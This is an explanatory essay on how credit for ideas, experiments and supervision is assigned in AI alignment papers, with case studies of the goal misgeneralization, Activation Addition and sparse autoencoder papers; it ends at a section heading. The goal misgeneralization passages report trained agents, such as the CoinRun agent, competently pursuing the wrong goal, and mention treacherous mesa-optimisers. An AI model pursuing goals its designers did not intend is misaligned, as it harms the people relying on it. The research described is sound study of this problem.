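# Who Has the Idea, Who Runs the Experiment and Who Gets the Credit in AI Alignment Papers

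## What are the roles in an alignment paper, and where is credit recorded?

AI alignment is research into how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, including systems that become more capable than the people checking them. Researchers work in universities, AI companies and small non-profit organisations, and sometimes alone in their spare time. Much of their discussion happens on two websites. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, has a smaller membership and a more technical tone.

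A writer can publish a forum post without review. Readers comment and vote on it afterward, and it can be anything from a half-page hunch to the full write-up of an experiment. A preprint is a complete paper in academic form that its authors put on a public server, usually arXiv, without waiting for peer review. A conference paper has passed anonymous peer review. In machine learning, conferences play the role that journals play in most sciences. The leading ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

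One project may appear in all of these forms, and even a forum post gives an idea a public date. But a project gets the stamp of publication only if reviewers accept it. In explaining their submission limits for 2027, the organisers of ICLR describe that stamp as a signal of quality that institutions use to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power.

### Originator, experimentalist, sponsor

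The originator is the person who first stated the idea, problem or proposed experiment that the paper develops. The experimentalist wrote the code, trained the models or ran the tests. The sponsor is a senior person, often a professor, who provides supervision, resources or academic standing.

In an invented example, a forum writer suggests checking whether a language model rewarded for short answers learns to leave out its own mistakes. Two students read the post and spend a summer building the test. A professor meets them every week and pays for the computing. The roles here fall to different people, but they don't have to. Bird, Hosseini and Plemmons (2023) point out in *Authors Without Borders* that for the first several centuries of research, the person who was curious about something also devised the method, ran the experiment and wrote the report. A researcher with an established name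 and a computing budget can still fill all three roles by testing an idea from their own post.

"Idea" also covers a wide range of contributions. Some originators only name a problem. Others state a testable hypothesis, or specify the training set-up and the result that would count as a failure. The more of the experiment the originator specifies, the harder it is to separate the idea from the research.

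### Four places to look for credit

The author list, the ordered names at the head of the paper, is the most valuable record of credit. Bird and colleagues note that authorship counts in decisions about hiring, promotion, tenure, funds, salary and bonuses. They also cite a survey of 8,364 researchers in which 46.6% had encountered problems with authorship or its misuse.

A contribution statement lists what each author of a paper did. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) encourages journals to collect this information because names alone don't show it. The committee acknowledges that these statements don't settle how much work, or what quality of work, should qualify someone as an author. A job candidate can point to a contribution statement, but anyone who only counts publications will miss it.

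In the acknowledgments, authors thank people who helped but are not coauthors. An acknowledgment probably does less for a person's career than any other form of credit, and at the big conferences it doesn't help the paper get accepted either. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to leave acknowledgments out of the submission so that reviewers cannot guess who wrote it. ICML authors also add them to the final version, after acceptance.

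Citations credit earlier work, and employers and funders also look at citation counts. But a citation credits a text, and a bare reference doesn't show whether the cited post supplied the paper's central idea or a passing comparison.

### What the order of names means

In most of computer science, the person who did most of the work is listed first and the supervisor last, as senior author. The others are listed between them in rough order of contribution. When two people shared the main work, an equal-contribution mark, usually an asterisk and a footnote, shows that their order doesn't reflect who did more. ICLR assumes that order reflects contribution. After the abstract deadline, a team may not add names, but it may reorder them "if the contribution among the authors changes".

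Parts of mathematics and economics list authors alphabetically, so first place doesn't indicate who contributed most. Bird and colleagues follow this custom and mention it in their preface. In *What's the Point of Authors?*, the philosopher Habgood-Coote notes that some fields order authors by seniority or at random. He adds that readers who cannot tell which custom a team followed fall back on assumptions, and may mistake a last author with a non-English surname for the least important contributor when that person runs the laboratory.

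None of these conventions reserves a position for the person who had the idea. In computer science, someone who contributed the idea but neither ran nor supervised the experiments usually appears in the middle of the author list, if at all.

### Does an idea make someone an author?

Medicine has the most explicit test. ICMJE recommends that every author meet all four of these criteria:

- a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
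- drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content
- approving the final version
- agreeing to answer for the whole work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy

A person who supplies only an idea meets ICMJE's first authorship criterion and none of the others, so a literal reading puts them in the acknowledgments. But ICMJE also says that everyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to take part in reviewing, drafting and approving the manuscript, so a team can't exclude a contributor by never showing them the draft. If the originator gave the team the idea directly, the team should invite them to take part, and they become an author by doing so. A sponsor who only raises money or supervises the group in a general way has no claim to an invitation.

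The forum writer in the invented case is harder to place, because the students found the idea in public. ICMJE does not say whether such a writer contributed to the "conception" of the students' study or only to the literature they read. On Habgood-Coote's account, a paper's achievement is what it adds to shared knowledge, its authors are the people responsible for that addition, and citation credits whatever the paper builds on. By that rule the writer gets a citation. This seems right if the post described a general problem, but less so if it laid out the experiment, because the students' design is then partly the writer's, and ICMJE counts design toward authorship.

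Other scientific bodies have different authorship rules. NCEAS's *Intellectual Credit*, a training guide for ecologists, presents ICMJE's rule alongside the Ecological Society of America's, which asks for a substantial contribution to at least one of the following: conceiving the ideas or experimental design, carrying out the study, analysing the data, or writing the manuscript. An ecologist can therefore claim authorship for a substantial idea alone, which ICMJE's rule doesn't allow medical researchers to do.

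The Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, splits research into 14 roles, and a team marks which of them each member filled. "Conceptualization" covers ideas and the framing of research goals. "Investigation" covers performing the experiments and collecting evidence, and "software" covers programming and testing code. This records the idea and the execution separately, which an author list cannot do. "Supervision" includes mentorship from outside the core team, so it fits mentors, meaning researchers who guide fellows or junior colleagues outside a university degree. The table applies the three schemes to a person who fills only one role.

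| Role | Closest CRediT entries | ICMJE | Ecological Society of America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | Conceptualization; methodology, if they designed the experiment | Acknowledgment, but only after a chance to help review and approve the paper | Author |
| Experimentalist | Investigation, software, formal analysis | Acknowledgment, but only after a chance to help review and approve the paper | Author |
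| Sponsor | Supervision, funding acquisition, resources | Acknowledgment | Not an author |

Under ICMJE's test, neither running the experiments nor having the idea is enough for authorship. In practice the experimentalist nearly always helps write the paper and so passes easily, while the person who had the idea may be in another city and not hear about the paper until it comes out.

In CRediT, the person who had the idea and someone who refined it in a meeting two months later can both be listed under "conceptualization", with nothing to distinguish them unless the team adds a label such as "lead" or "supporting". CRediT also has no rule for who becomes an author. NCEAS reports that many teams set their own by requiring a minimum number of roles.

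### What the conferences require

Alignment papers mostly go to machine learning venues, whose authorship rules are much less detailed. ICML comes closest to defining authorship. Under its 2026 *Peer-review Ethics*, authors must be "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution to the research", and the final version should acknowledge everyone else who contributed. ICML used the same wording in 2022. "Exactly" forbids leaving out a real contributor as well as adding an honorary one, but who qualifies depends on "significant", which ICML doesn't define. Habgood-Coote thinks that word invites abuse, because senior authors can set a higher standard for their colleagues' work while making their own planning and conception look especially important.

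The NeurIPS 2026 handbook has no comparable test. It fixes the set of names at the abstract deadline, lets authors reorder them freely, and bars AI agents and language models from authorship. ICLR's 2027 guidelines do not define an author either, but they limit how many submissions a person may appear on. The maximum is 20, and only one of those may lack an author qualified to review, which in practice means someone with an earlier paper at a recognised venue. The ICLR organisers admit that this second limit tempts qualified researchers to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in. It also gives newcomers a new reason to seek a sponsor, since a newcomer with two papers to submit now needs a qualified co-author on at least one of them.

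The same conferences have rules about crediting earlier ideas. ICML requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced the work, and NeurIPS requires them to cite any paper that influenced it. NeurIPS treats preprints the same as published papers, but neither conference mentions forum posts, so an author could argue that a post is not a "publication" or a "paper". That argument would be hard to make at ICLR, which asks researchers in its code of ethics to credit the creators of ideas, inventions and artefacts, and to acknowledge all contributions.

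In 2026 NeurIPS also introduced a "Concept & Feasibility" category for what it describes as highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. NeurIPS still asks for preliminary results in its handbook, so the person with the idea has to run some experiments or find somebody who will.

### Why one list of names cannot do everything

Some of this disorder comes from careless rule-making, but Habgood-Coote argues that part of it is built into authorship. He distinguishes five jobs of an author list. It gives credit for an intellectual achievement. It creates a speaker who vouches for the claims and will defend or retract them. It helps readers judge how far to trust the paper, and it identifies whom to praise or blame. It also supports a market in which researchers trade recognition for posts and promotions.

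The different jobs of an author list can call for different names. Habgood-Coote borrows an example from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed a Nobel laureate unsure whether to sign a student's paper. The paper might go unread without the laureate's name, but the student would get too little of the credit if the laureate signed. Another example is Gaspard de Prony, who had unemployed hairdressers compute mathematical tables by repeated addition and subtraction. The hairdressers deserved credit for the tables but could not have defended the work against a critic, so on one view of authorship Prony was the only author.

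People in different roles on an alignment paper similarly have different grounds for being listed as authors. The originator deserves credit for the idea. The experimentalist also deserves credit, and is the person best able to answer for the code. A sponsor who did little of the work mainly adds credibility. One defence of listing such a sponsor, which Habgood-Coote takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, is that staking a reputation on a paper is itself a contribution. Habgood-Coote replies that this cannot justify dropping an obscure contributor to make the author list look stronger, because being unknown does not make anyone's work worth less.

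He proposes abolishing authorship and naming contributors, writers, spokespersons and guarantors separately. His own first page lists about forty contributors and names him in each of the other roles. Machine learning has not adopted this system, and its author lists still have to serve all five purposes.

### Two standards for judging credit

Credit can be judged against two standards. One is the paper's own account of who did what, in its contribution statement, footnotes and acknowledgments. If the acknowledgments thank someone for the central idea but the author list omits that person, readers can see the gap. The other is the custom of the field, which for most alignment papers means the machine learning convention on author order and the conference rules on contribution and citation. People who originate an idea are under-credited when they receive less recognition than their documented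 contribution earns by a stated standard, and over-credited when they receive more.

A paper's account of who did what isn't neutral, because it comes from the people who divided the credit, and people tend to overestimate their own share. Herz and colleagues (2020), whose results NCEAS reproduces, asked researchers to estimate their percentage contributions to ten published papers they had co-written, and the totals for each paper ranged from 117% to 258%. NCEAS also warns that a group may overlook a junior member's idea until a senior member repeats it, so even an honest account can credit the wrong person with the idea.

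Authorship customs can be plainly unfair. The seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle took sole authorship of all his papers, though his assistants did almost all the experimental work. Habgood-Coote suggests that readers of the time would have trusted only a gentleman's word. In other cases, custom can excuse what looks unjust to outsiders. Jocelyn Bell Burnell was second author on a paper that came from her work on pulsars, and the case has become a standard example of credit denied. But Habgood-Coote records that she considered second place consistent with the norms of astrophysics.

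## What happened when forum posts proposed an experiment and other people ran it?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments in which a trained AI agent kept its skills in a new setting and used them to pursue the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger had asked for such a demonstration on the Alignment Forum in 2019, and Matthew Barnett had replied with a detailed design for one. Neither is an author of the paper, but it cites both posts and lists who on the team did what, so readers can trace most parts of the work to the person who thought of them.

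### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The designers choose the reward, but they don't directly choose the agent's aim. If two aims would earn the same reward throughout training, the agent may learn either.

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style environments that generate new levels so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing them. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because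 it had learned something closer to "move right" than to "get the coin".

Agents more often fail in unfamiliar settings by getting stuck or dying, which the team calls a failure of capability generalization. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The team considers this more dangerous because a competent agent can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

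The team ran two follow-up tests to find out why the CoinRun agent behaved this way. In the first, they placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. In the second, they separately examined the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, and its critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The team then let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. An actor guided by the critic should have stopped there or come back, so the actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals.

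### Mazes, keys and chests

In the first maze experiment, the team trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent relied on location until that region was quite large.

In a second maze, which had no special corner, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this is an error depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which "yellow line" leaves open. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and say the behaviour would be goal misgeneralization if the agent were meant to collect lines.

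In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach its own inventory of keys, displayed in the corner of the screen. This evidence is weaker than the CoinRun evidence because the team says the agent "routinely" put keys first but doesn't give a rate, and the agent did open some chests along the way.

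### What the forum posts had asked for

Hubinger's proposals came in two posts about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) lists several possible experiments. One was to train an agent in an environment where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives would lead to different behavior. The CoinRun, maze and key experiments use this basic design. Hubinger called the post "mostly just a brain dump" and expected any of the proposals to take a lot more work to finish. Readers could take one on without permission, but Hubinger asked them in a footnote to "please do say that you got the idea from here" and to get in touch about any results.

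The second post, *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment*, appeared on 23 September 2019 and described the experiment Hubinger most wanted someone to do. It defined the failure almost as Langosco and colleagues later did, as a model whose capabilities carry over to a new setting but whose objective doesn't. In its example, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end, and is then tested in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. An agent that finds its way skilfully to the arrow instead of the end has kept its ability but followed the wrong goal, whereas one that gets lost has failed to generalise at all.

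Barnett replied within days with *A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment*, which supplied the rules of Keys and Chests. Keys would be scarce in training and plentiful in the test, and Barnett predicted that the agent would learn to collect them for their own sake. To check the result, Barnett proposed testing the agent in a maze much larger than the training mazes, to show that it was competent, and comparing it with two hand-coded programs, one best at collecting keys and the other best at opening chests.

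### What the team kept and what it changed

Keys and Chests stayed close to Barnett's design. Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, a Procgen game, and set the ratios at two to one. They left out the hand-coded programs. Barnett had expected the agent to earn no reward in the test, so the failure was milder than predicted.

Hubinger's maze changed more. In the post, the agent was supposed to reach a place, the end of the maze, but might learn to seek an object, the arrow, instead. The team reversed this, so its agent was supposed to find an object, the cheese, but went to a place. The paper says the maze implements "an idea from" Hubinger, which is fair, but someone on the team still had to design the test.

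Both posts also had the more ambitious aim of investigating mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Barnett offered the game as a minimal environment for creating one, and Hubinger thought a model would need some internal search before its objective could fail in the way that interested him. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher with a similar proposal, disagreed. He argued in a comment that a model could learn rules of thumb that work well in new settings without doing any search, and that researchers could still infer a goal from its behaviour.

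The experiments support Shah on this point, at least as the team first interpreted them. Langosco and colleagues used simple networks and wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". One of them may since have softened that view. In a comment on a later forum post, *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer*, someone who believed they had written that sentence said that whether it holds depends on the definition, because an agent that reliably solves mazes could reasonably count as an optimiser.

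Neither post mentioned CoinRun, the most persuasive of the experiments. Hubinger had warned that a demonstration could be trivial if researchers deliberately made two goals indistinguishable during training, and had expected that finding a more natural environment would take up much of the project. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's authors, found one in CoinRun. The standard version already puts the coin at the end of every level, so the team could train on the ordinary game and change only the test. The team also tested a published agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, and it ran past the coin too.

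*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) announced the team's results on LessWrong in June 2021. In the comments, Shah was glad that the experiments "have finally been run" and singled out CoinRun as particularly clear. Jacob Hilton, who had helped create Procgen, had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

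### Who did what, author by author

The original team met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together in small groups to work on AI safety projects. The camp also helped to fund the work, together with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In their contribution statement, Langosco and colleagues divide the work as follows:

- **Jack Koch** proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization, independently of Langosco. Koch also helped set up and train the CoinRun agent and helped write the paper.
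- **Lauro Langosco** proposed the same demonstration and worked on the CoinRun training, the modified games and the writing. Langosco also ran the repeated CoinRun and maze experiments and helped Sharkey with the tests of the actor and critic.
- **Lee Sharkey** suggested using Procgen, conceived the CoinRun demonstration and helped train the agent. Sharkey also conceived the actor and critic tests, ran them with Langosco's help, and was one of the writers.
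- **Jacob Pfau** helped train the CoinRun agent and modify the games, but isn't listed among the writers.
- **David Krueger** joined after the first preprint. He proposed the formal definition and the experiment that varied the region where the cheese could appear, and made major contributions to the writing.

**Laurent Orseau**, who is missing from the official author list, ran one experiment to a specification by Langosco and Krueger.

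The statement credits Koch and Langosco with the idea of demonstrating goal misgeneralization, but Hubinger had published that idea more than a year before the camp. The word "independently" in the statement presumably means independently of each other, though they may also have thought of the demonstration before they read Hubinger's post. Either way, the statement only divides credit within the team, so someone who read nothing else would conclude that the idea started with the team.

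Krueger's contribution was an idea too. His definition adapts work by Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg from 2018, which distinguishes "agents" that pursue objectives from "devices" that follow fixed rules. Suppose τ is a trajectory, the record of what a trained program saw and did. The definition asks which explanation makes that record more probable. Nobody knows which objective or rule produced the behaviour, so the calculation averages over the candidates, weighting each by its prior probability η:

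agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible objectives R

device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules d

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the program earns a low reward in the test but still behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, meaning that agent(τ) is greater than device(τ) on average.

Orseau tested this definition in a simple grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered because the program could no longer navigate. The definition thus correctly separated the two kinds of failure in a toy case, but the team says it is hard to use beyond that, because there is no obvious way to choose the prior over objectives and the computation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

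### An author list that kept changing

The names changed between 2021 and 2022. The asterisks mark equal contribution.

| Where the names appear | Names, in order |
|---|---|
| LessWrong post announcing the first preprint, June 2021 | Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le, Lee Sharkey |
| ICML page for the earlier version | Lauro Langosco, Lee Sharkey |
| Official ICML paper, July 2022 | Lauro Langosco\*, Jack Koch\*, Lee Sharkey\*, Jacob Pfau, David Krueger |
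| Title slide of the ICML talk | Lauro Langosco\*, Jack Koch\*, Lee Sharkey\*, Jacob Pfau, Laurent Orseau, David Krueger |

The shortest author list, on the page for Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, may name only the people who presented the work. The other changes to the author list matter more. Sharkey moved from last place to third and was marked as an equal contributor, which fits his having conceived the paper's best experiment. Krueger took last place, where machine learning papers usually list the supervisor, although the contribution statement credits him only with ideas and writing.

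James Le is listed as a collaborator in the 2021 post but doesn't appear in the 2022 paper's author list, contribution statement or acknowledgments. The team doesn't explain why. Le may have left early or asked not to be included, and the paper had changed a lot by then, so the omission doesn't prove that Le was treated unfairly. But readers can't tell from the final paper what Le contributed.

The ICML proceedings list five authors for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Orseau isn't among them because he joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors. Langosco and colleagues stated twice in the official paper that his contributions were "worthy of authorship". They also listed him on the title slide of their talk and added him as an author on the revised preprint, which keeps the 2021 date of its first version.

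In 2022, ICML required a paper's author list to include everyone who made a significant contribution and no one else. The team said its official list broke this rule because ICML's deadline made the rule impossible to follow. Whether a citation credits Orseau now depends on which version the writer copied.

### The name came from someone else

In 2021 the team called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure", a term it attributes to Hubinger. Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and by 2022 the paper was titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The official ICML version thanks Shah for guidance and feedback, but not for the term. In the revised preprint, the team added thanks for the term and cited a paper by Shah and six colleagues that used it. The team explained that it had switched terms to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and having two names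 for one thing.

The change seems to have been made in a hurry. One sentence in the ICML version says that a promising method might "increase goal misgeneralization", the opposite of what the authors must have meant, probably because somebody had replaced "objective robustness" with the new term throughout the text. The missing thanks may have been an oversight from the same rush.

Coining a term rarely justifies authorship, and an acknowledgment seems right for this one. But readers now search for the subject under Shah's term, so the official paper should have said where the term came from. Shah lost little by the omission, having published a paper under the same name.

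### Does each grade of credit fit?

Across the official paper and the revised preprint, people received these grades of credit:

| Credit | Who received it | Documented contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger | Ideas, experiments and writing in different mixtures |
| Author of the preprint, thanked in the official paper | Orseau | Ran the grid experiment; co-devised the theory behind the definition |
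| Thanked and cited | Hubinger | Maze idea; guidance and feedback throughout |
| Thanked, and cited for the name in the preprint | Shah | The name; guidance and feedback throughout |
| Thanked only | Max Chiswick and the other camp organisers | Bringing the team together; Chiswick also helped adapt the training code |
| Cited only | Barnett | Design of Keys and Chests |
| Cited only | McGill and Legg | Co-devised the theory behind the definition |

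Orseau, McGill and Legg had developed the theory together, but only Orseau became an author, by running an experiment. The theory itself received the usual credit, a citation. The team treated Barnett's idea the same way, as earlier work it had built on.

Barnett's case for authorship is strongest when compared with Orseau's. The team called it worthy of authorship when Orseau ran one experiment that other people had designed, but Barnett received a citation for designing one that other people ran. If designing and running an experiment counted equally, both or neither would be authors. The Ecological Society of America accepts a substantial contribution to experimental design as grounds for authorship, so Barnett has at least an arguable claim under its rule.

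There are good reasons for the difference, though. Orseau worked with the team on its paper, while Barnett had published a suggestion for anyone to use. Barnett hadn't checked the code or agreed to answer for the results, and a team can't make someone an author without their consent. Keys and Chests was one of several demonstrations, and the paper didn't depend on it. To qualify as an author under ICMJE's test, Barnett would also have had to help revise the paper and approve it.

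A citation therefore seems about right for Barnett, especially since the team wrote that Keys and Chests was "first suggested by Barnett (2019)", which is more informative than most acknowledgments. Barnett still deserved a line of thanks, because the team thanked several people by name for feedback on a draft, and designing a whole experiment is a larger contribution.

Hubinger has a better claim to authorship. The 2019 posts set out the general experiment and explained what would count as a failure, and Hubinger then advised the team throughout the project. Krueger also contributed ideas and an experiment and, according to the contribution statement, ran none of the tests, but he became an author. The clearest difference on record is that Krueger did much of the writing. If Hubinger had reviewed the manuscript closely and approved the final version, ICMJE's rules would probably have allowed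 authorship. No public record shows whether the team offered this or whether Hubinger would have wanted it.

But Hubinger's proposal left the hardest practical problem unsolved. It had been public for about 20 months when the team released its first preprint, and the team knew of no earlier demonstration. Sharkey's choice of CoinRun, and the work of training and testing the agents, provided evidence for what had been only a plausible suggestion. Hubinger had also invited others to run the experiments, asking only for a mention and news of any results. He didn't give up credit for the idea by inviting others to use it, but the invitation makes it hard to argue that the team owed him a place on the author list.

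Langosco and colleagues cite Hubinger's maze post once, for the maze, although it had proposed the whole kind of demonstration that they carried out. They credit Hubinger elsewhere for earlier work on the underlying distinction. They also misdate the post to 2020, which makes it look later than Barnett's post, which was a response to it. A sentence saying that Hubinger had proposed such a demonstration in 2019 would have corrected both problems, though a later paper that cited only Langosco and colleagues still wouldn't credit Hubinger.

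## Where do originators stand in the author list when they join the paper?

Hubinger and Barnett did not join the team that ran their experiments. On three other alignment papers, the person who had the idea joined the team and became an author. Alexander Turner was listed first of six authors on one, Lee Sharkey last of five on another, and Scott Garrabrant second of two on the third.

### Activation Addition: the programmer in last place

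A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A stack of layers revises these numbers before the model predicts the next token. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, steered a model by changing the numbers partway through, with no retraining. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a steering vector. They then added a multiple of it at the same layer while the model processed an ordinary prompt:

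steered activations = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

Here h stands for the activations of the ordinary prompt, h₊ and h₋ for those of the two contrasting prompts, and c for the strength of the push, typically between 3 and 15.

Most of the tests used GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult, but with the love vector added it continued with a declaration of love. For a more systematic test, the team made a vector for weddings and had the model complete "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times for each of its 48 layers. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without the vector. On 29,774 factual sentences unrelated to weddings, the vector made almost no difference to the model's answers.

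The method came out of earlier work by Turner, Peli Grietzer and Lisa Thiergart, who had used the same kind of addition to change the goal of a simple agent in a grid world. The language-model version appeared in a forum post before the paper. Whether academics had already found the method is a separate dispute. The contribution statement credits Turner with "conceptualization", and the paper mentions that the first author got several striking results in the first hour of using the technique.

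The team later expanded the paper, added a seventh author and changed the author order. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) cites the paper with the new order. The last column below summarises the contribution statement from an expanded version.

| Author | Place at first | Place later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | 1 | 1 | Conceived the work, managed the team, implemented core features, designed many experiments, found many steering vectors, wrote much of the original post |
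| Lisa Thiergart | 2 | 2 | Suggested varying where in the prompt to add the vector, ran that experiment, worked on theory |
| David Udell | 3 | 4 | Wrote and edited the original post, produced qualitative results |
| Gavin Leech | 4 | 3 | Designed new experiments and figures, formalised the algorithm, reviewed the literature, wrote the main text from the post |
| Juan Vazquez | – | 5 | Wrote part of the text, ran toxicity, sentiment and other experiments |
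| Ulisse Mini | 5 | 6 | Supported the infrastructure, ran experiments on three other models |
| Monte MacDiarmid | 6 | 7 | Wrote most of the main code library |

An earlier version of the statement was more generous to MacDiarmid, crediting "most of the code, experiments, and quantitative results".

Turner, listed first, managed the team, and MacDiarmid, listed last, did most of the programming and testing. A reader who assumes the usual machine learning order would take Turner for the junior researcher who built the system and MacDiarmid for the supervisor. The first page of the earlier version gives MacDiarmid's affiliation as "Independent Scholar", an unlikely description of someone who runs a laboratory. A reader who sees only the citation would miss this, because citations don't include affiliations.

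The middle of the list is misleading too. Thiergart is in second place, and the contribution statement credits him or her with one experiment, the idea behind it and some theory. That is a real contribution, but smaller than "most of the code, experiments, and quantitative results". The statement gives no reason for the order, but Thiergart's part in the earlier grid-world research or a share in running the project may explain it.

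Turner's first place is easier to defend. Turner also wrote code, designed experiments and found many of the steering vectors, so Turner wasn't a manager taking credit for other people's work. Turner is last on two related papers, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, where Mini is first, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, where Nina Rimsky is first. The usual convention may well fit those papers. It would fit *Activation Addition* better if MacDiarmid were second or shared an equal-contribution mark with Turner.

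#### From post to paper

When the team announced the paper on LessWrong, it separately described who had done what to turn the post into a paper. Turner had coordinated the work, secured funding and given feedback. Thiergart had helped manage the project, MacDiarmid had run additional experiments, and Leech was the "technical writer". The team credited Udell for the post on which it based the paper. Turner's tasks at this stage were mostly those of a sponsor, which would normally earn last place. The case for listing Turner first rests on the idea and the work behind the original post.

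Leech's move from fourth place to third, ahead of Udell, seems fair, because "technical writer" understates Leech's role. The post's tests of the wedding vector used sentences from essays that GPT-4 had written about weddings and shipping. For the paper, the team sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a large public collection of web pages, and checked whether the vector helped the model predict the half that mentioned weddings without hurting its predictions on the rest. Leech's contributions included new experiments, a step-by-step statement of the algorithm and a review of earlier research, which account for much of the difference between a paper and a post. On a personal page about the paper, Leech records 190 hours of work, nearly five full-time weeks, and the role of "co-author".

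Vazquez's place, fifth of seven, is harder to judge. The toxicity and sentiment experiments made up much of the expanded paper, and the claims based on them changed most between versions. One version reported the best results yet on reducing toxicity. Turner and colleagues withdrew that claim in a later version because stronger methods had appeared and further tests were less favourable. On one standard set of prompts, the love vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while the best competing method reached 0.090. On a second set, from an internet message board, the vector lowered the score only from 0.323 to 0.305, while the best competitor reached 0.205. Someone who joins late and runs the benchmarks that a paper's main claim depends on could reasonably expect a higher place.

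These new experiments also explain why the team stopped crediting MacDiarmid with most of the experiments, but not why the revised statement mentions only MacDiarmid's code. The earlier statement had credited MacDiarmid with most of the quantitative results, and the expanded paper still reported the tests on GPT-2-XL. Contribution statements, like author lists, can lose information as a paper grows.

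Two other people did hands-on work but received thanks instead of authorship. Garrett Baker ran tests on GPT-J, a larger model. Grietzer, who had helped develop the method in the grid-world agent, independently searched for good settings. Langosco and colleagues had considered one experiment enough to make Orseau an author, so the two teams seem to have had different standards for authorship.

Other researchers cite the paper as "Turner et al., 2023", which includes the originator's name but not MacDiarmid's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses that citation for activation engineering in general, the practice of controlling a model by modifying its activations, so the originator's name is attached to a whole family of methods.

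### Sparse autoencoders: one paper under two names

Researchers who want to know what a language model is computing would like to find parts of it that each have one meaning. Individual neurons often don't, because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction that cuts across many neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a dictionary of features, using only a few at a time:

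c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The activations are x, and each row of the matrix M is one feature in the dictionary. The numbers in c give the strength of each feature, b is a learned adjustment, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The reconstruction, x̂, is the sum of the features weighted by their strengths. Training lowers a loss with two terms, the first penalising reconstruction errors and the second penalising the use of many features. The researchers choose α to balance the two.

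To measure whether the features made sense, the team gave GPT-4 passages in which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model, the features scored well above the alternatives, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s".

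The reconstructions were far from complete. When the team replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

#### The originator who joined and the two who didn't

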